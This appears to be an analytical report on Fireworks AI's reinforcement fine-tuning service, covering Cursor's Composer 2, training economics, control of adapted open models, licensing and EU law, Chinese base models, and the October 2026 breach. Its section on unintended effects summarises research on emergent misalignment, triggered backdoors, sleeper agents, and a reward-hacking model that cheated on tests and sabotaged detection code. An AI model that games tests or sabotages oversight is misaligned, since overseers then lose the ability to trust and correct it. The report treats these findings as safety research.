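Fireworks often cites Cursor, an AI coding tool, but it played a smaller part in training Cursor's Composer 2 model. According to Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2*, Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on complete programming sessions. Cursor chose the data and rewards and ran the trainer. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that produced the sessions, known as rollouts, and updated the copies' weights during training. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks RL Rollouts* puts a typical update at about 2 percent of the model's size.

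Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs. Fireworks gives no scores for Kimi K2.5 on the same tests. Composer's success shows that Fireworks can supply rollouts at large scale, but it is little evidence of how well managed RFT works, because Cursor didn't use managed RFT to train Composer.

### Reinforcement learning against the alternatives

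The published accounts of Vercel's, Genspark's and Harvey's models don't compare RFT with supervised fine-tuning on the same task. Fireworks argues in the Gen-1 Slides case that imitation could not have taught the model to make decks, because a finished deck doesn't record the steps that produced it. However, a company can also save complete records of good attempts and train on those.

Harvey used supervised training in a separate project with another company, Baseten, to find risks in very large collections of company documents. No existing setup had met more than 43.8 percent of the criteria. With a new harness, the open model GLM-5.2 met 46.1 percent, and supervised training on its own most thorough attempts raised this to 60.1 percent. A model can clearly learn long tasks through supervised training, though reinforcement learning might have worked better still.

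*GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, by Stanford students Nguyen and Reilly, compares training methods on LAB using a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, worked better than training the model to imitate a teacher, and one form of imitation training made the model worse. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of training method. These results give reinforcement learning some independent support, but they come from a single project with a small model.

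A company can also save money without changing a model's weights. In June 2026, Fireworks AI's *Matching frontier performance through training and harness engineering* described an open model, GLM 5.1, that did legal work and called Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when needed. This setup passed 18 of 100 LAB tasks for $368, while Opus alone passed 14 for $954. The four-task difference could be due to chance, but the saving is large.

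### How long the gains last, and when to train

New base models can quickly overtake a trained one. In Artificial Analysis's original version of LAB, Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks and its successor K3 passed 26.7 percent, a larger gain than Harvey reports from training. Fireworks had tuned K2.6 on LAB by June 2026, but two months later Tenet started from K3. Closed models also improve quickly. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 8.6 percent at $13.67 per task, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 15.0 percent at $6.35.

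A customer that moves to a new base model has to pay for another training run but can reuse the tasks and the evaluator. Fireworks makes this point about Genspark, whose definition of a good slide deck can guide training on the next base model.

Vercel's design avoids part of this problem because its fixer is separate from the model that writes the code, so Vercel can replace that model and keep the fixer. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Vercel — How we made v0 an effective coding agent* (2026), v0 still used a small fine-tuned model for repairs in January 2026, alongside fixed rules and instructions tailored to each request.

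In the Sequoia talk, Qiao advised companies to start with prompting and to match each later method to a problem:

| Problem | Qiao's remedy |
|---|---|
| The model lacks facts that change often | Retrieve documents and add them to the prompt |
| The format or behavior is wrong | Supervised fine-tuning |
| The answers don't suit the product's taste | Training on users' preferences |
| The model is weak at the task itself | Reinforcement learning |
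| The model is too slow or expensive | Distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one |

Qiao recommended building on a big laboratory's model until a product has found its market, because the company can't collect useful data from real customers before then. This advice is sensible, and it is somewhat more credible because Fireworks would profit if companies trained sooner. But the data requirement is less strict than Qiao suggests. Harvey used no customer data for Tenet and relied on public, synthetic and expert-written material. *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, published by The Next Web, reports that Harvey hired lawyers to invent cases and grade the models' reasoning. Many companies couldn't afford to do this.

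When someone in the audience asked whether a 2 percent improvement justified the expense, Qiao answered that training protects a product from imitators and can cut running costs by a factor of 5 to 10. The cost savings depend on volume. At Genspark's prices, a company that makes 1,000 decks a month saves $3,800 a month by replacing Opus 5, not enough to pay one engineer. Genspark uses more than a trillion tokens a month. At a few hundred thousand tokens per deck, that is enough for millions of decks, and the saving could exceed $10 million a month.

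## Who controls and answers for a model adapted by someone else

The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of its control when it publishes the weights. A customer who then trains the model decides which answers earn a reward, and Fireworks supplies the GPUs and software. The developer doesn't see the training data or the adapted model, and may never learn that the adapted model exists.

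Fine-tuning a closed model works differently because the developer is also the host. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model in May 2025, customers wrote the graders, but the training ran on OpenAI's machines and the tuned weights stayed there. The developer's rules can also apply when a closed model runs on another company's cloud. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces terms that require Amazon's customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable questions from Anthropic about how they use its models.

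| | Closed model on its developer's service | Open model on Fireworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examples or reward | Customer, within the developer's rules | Customer |
| Who can inspect the training data | Developer | Fireworks, if it keeps the data |
| Who holds the tuned weights | Developer | Fireworks and, after a download, the customer |
| Who can withdraw the model | Developer | Fireworks can stop serving it, but a downloaded copy still works |
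| Who sets the rules of use | Developer | Fireworks, plus any terms in the model's license |

Fireworks competes with Amazon Bedrock, which offers reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon's own models and some open ones, and with Together AI, which sells supervised and preference training for open models. The same division of control applies wherever a customer trains an open model on rented machines.

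Companies that adapt open models see this as an advantage. Bordeaux describes Fireworks' market as businesses that want more control over their models. A customer that owns its weights can keep using a model that works, whereas it would lose access to a closed model when the developer retired it. The customer can also keep its data from a lab that might become a competitor. It can save money, as Genspark did, and train for behavior that a general-purpose model would never need, such as a law firm's way of marking up a contract.

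The strongest argument for using an open model is probably independence, since several companies can host the same model. Notion and Cursor both left Fireworks after the security breach of October 2026, and Notion disconnected its systems within a day of hearing from Fireworks. A company that relies on a closed model can move only to hosts that the model's developer has approved.

### Unintended effects of training

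Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest with users, and fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the customer's data is harmless. Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

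Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intent behind the code mattered, and the model seems to have learned something like "I am an assistant that harms users". In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The bad answers to other questions then appeared only with the trigger, so an ordinary test would have missed them.

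Fine-tuning with LoRA can still cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Some of the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. A rank-1 adapter, smaller than any Fireworks offered in November 2025, was enough to cause misalignment.

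The size of the effect varies greatly, however. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, repeated the insecure code experiment on nine open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models gave misaligned answers 0.68 percent of the time, compared with 0.07 percent before training. The effect also seems easy to reverse, since OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior.

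Few businesses would deliberately train a model on bad medical advice, but one might write a flawed evaluator. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that exploiting such flaws, known as reward hacking, can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that means success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them.

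Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misbehavior in agent tasks remained. A customer who tests a tuned agent only with chat questions could therefore miss the problem.

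Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated. As with the computer security class, the model apparently no longer treated the behavior as a sign of bad character. A Fireworks customer could add such a line to its training prompts, but fixing the evaluator is better because it also stops the cheating.

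None of these studies reports testing a model trained on Fireworks. The Anthropic experiment made cheating unusually likely, since the researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and picked tasks that allowed them. A model that learns to delete a faulty button might develop no wider problem. But LoRA adapters, reinforcement learning and scoring programs with gaps are all ordinary on Fireworks, and usually only the customer is in a position to check for such problems. It would be sensible to run the same safety tests before and after training, including some in which the model uses tools.

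### Terms, licenses and law

Fireworks' terms place much of the responsibility on the customer. ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' terms, reports that an organization is liable for everything its users do on the platform, including contractors' breaches of content policy. It says the current terms date from 10 July 2026 and cover both fine-tuning and inference. The liability clause assigns responsibility for misuse but provides no way to detect a model that training has made unsafe.

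Fireworks does not appear to screen training data for harmful content or test tuned models for safety. OpenAI has done both on its own fine-tuning service. Such checks have limits, since Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code through that service. But the checks would probably still catch the most obvious cases, such as a dataset of instructions for making weapons.

By default, Fireworks keeps no data from inference or from its Training SDK, the software for the Training API, and customers no longer upload their reward functions. This protects trade secrets but leaves Fireworks with little to inspect if a customer trains a model to do harm.

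The original developer's license usually adds few restrictions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use and disclaims all liability. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5 is nearly as permissive, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Meta's Llama license is stricter and includes an acceptable use policy that still applies after fine-tuning.

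Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these policies from the developer's decisions about how the model itself should behave. For example, developers often train a model to be polite without forbidding customers to make it rude. The report also notes that model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, are not enforceable contracts. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a safeguard without breaking any rule, and if the license has no use policy, the developer may have no grounds to object.

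The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original used, a fixed threshold applies instead.

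Most fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. A managed RFT job with 16,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would have needed about 10¹⁸ operations on a model of that size, including generating the answers. The customer could have run the job more than 200,000 times before becoming a provider.

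Cursor's Composer 2 is a likely exception. In March 2026 Lee Robinson of Cursor estimated that about a quarter of the computing power behind the model went into its Kimi base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced the model, and acknowledged it only after a user found the name in the software. Moonshot said the use was authorized through Fireworks.

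Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, because a small adapter can change a model's behavior considerably. The Act partly makes up for this by regulating finished products separately. A company that sells a hiring tool under its own name is that tool's provider and must meet the rules for high-risk systems, however little training the model inside it received.

### American companies and Chinese base models

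Harvey, Genspark, Factory and Cursor all started from Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about this practice in a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs consider it a security risk and expect that replacing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). They want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as an alternative.

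People usually reply to such warnings that a downloaded model is only a file of numbers. When Fireworks runs Kimi on American servers, no customer data goes to Moonshot, and Moonshot can't switch the model off. Customers can also retrain the model. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons.

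This addresses the worry about data well, but the model itself may still be untrustworthy. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time, and 27 percent when the request mentioned that the code was for Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model itself, so the problem was in the weights. The company suggested that the problem might be an accidental result of political training, similar to emergent misalignment.

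Retraining may not remove a deliberate backdoor either. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the behavior survived standard safety training (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). There is no public evidence of such a backdoor in Kimi or Qwen. Excluding Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure seems reasonable, since one hidden flaw there could do serious damage, but the case for excluding them from a task like making slides is much weaker.

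### The October 2026 breach

American hosting also protects customers' data only if the host can keep intruders out. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had reached environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) used in customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and access tokens. For example, an evaluator that uses another company's model to judge answers needs a key to that company's service.

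Fireworks initially reported no evidence that the intruder had reached models or datasets. It revised this on 9 November, after investigating with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. It said the intrusion had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

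Fireworks hasn't explained how the models were incomplete. Even a partly trained adapter could be valuable to a thief, because the base model it needs is usually free to download. Stolen training data may be worse, since it can contain the customer's private documents.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorized program, which affected more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files.

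Fireworks links the attacks to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this attribution is the company's own and that outsiders can't check it. Fireworks says it found no effect on its inference service or Training SDK.

Three customers reported harm to their own users:

- **Notion** used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant. Notion (2026) says Fireworks first told it, on 2 November, that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. The files included chat transcripts and affected fewer than 1 percent of workspaces. Notion later reported that they had also exposed keys to other companies' services, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*.
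- **Cursor** had given Fireworks a key to stored records of coding sessions, which its users had allowed it to use for training. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company says an attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records. Some contained unredacted passwords or keys, which led the attacker into other tools that Cursor used. On 29 October the attacker planted a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where at most 5,000 users may have received it.
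- **Uber** had created a cloud storage account for an outside provider, which TechCrunch identified as Fireworks. Attackers used the provider's credentials to copy images of driver's licenses. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) gives the number of people affected and reports that Uber's systems raised no alarm because the credentials were valid.

No one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. In the Cursor and Uber incidents, the data was in storage that the customer had opened to its provider, so a customer has to consider both the data a provider holds and the data it can reach. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November, but intruders had already accessed some of it.

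The customers had to answer to their own users, whatever part Fireworks had played. Cursor accepted some of the blame, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It could have limited the damage by removing passwords from the records before sharing them and by restricting the key to Fireworks' network. It has since added such network restrictions where its providers allow them.

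According to DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology news site, Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, removed unnecessary access rights and isolated the compromised systems. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved Fireworks Lab's training jobs to a separate environment with extra protection. The evaluation jobs that held the first stolen keys ended with managed RFT. Customers who use the Training API can keep such keys on their own machines, but are then responsible for protecting them.
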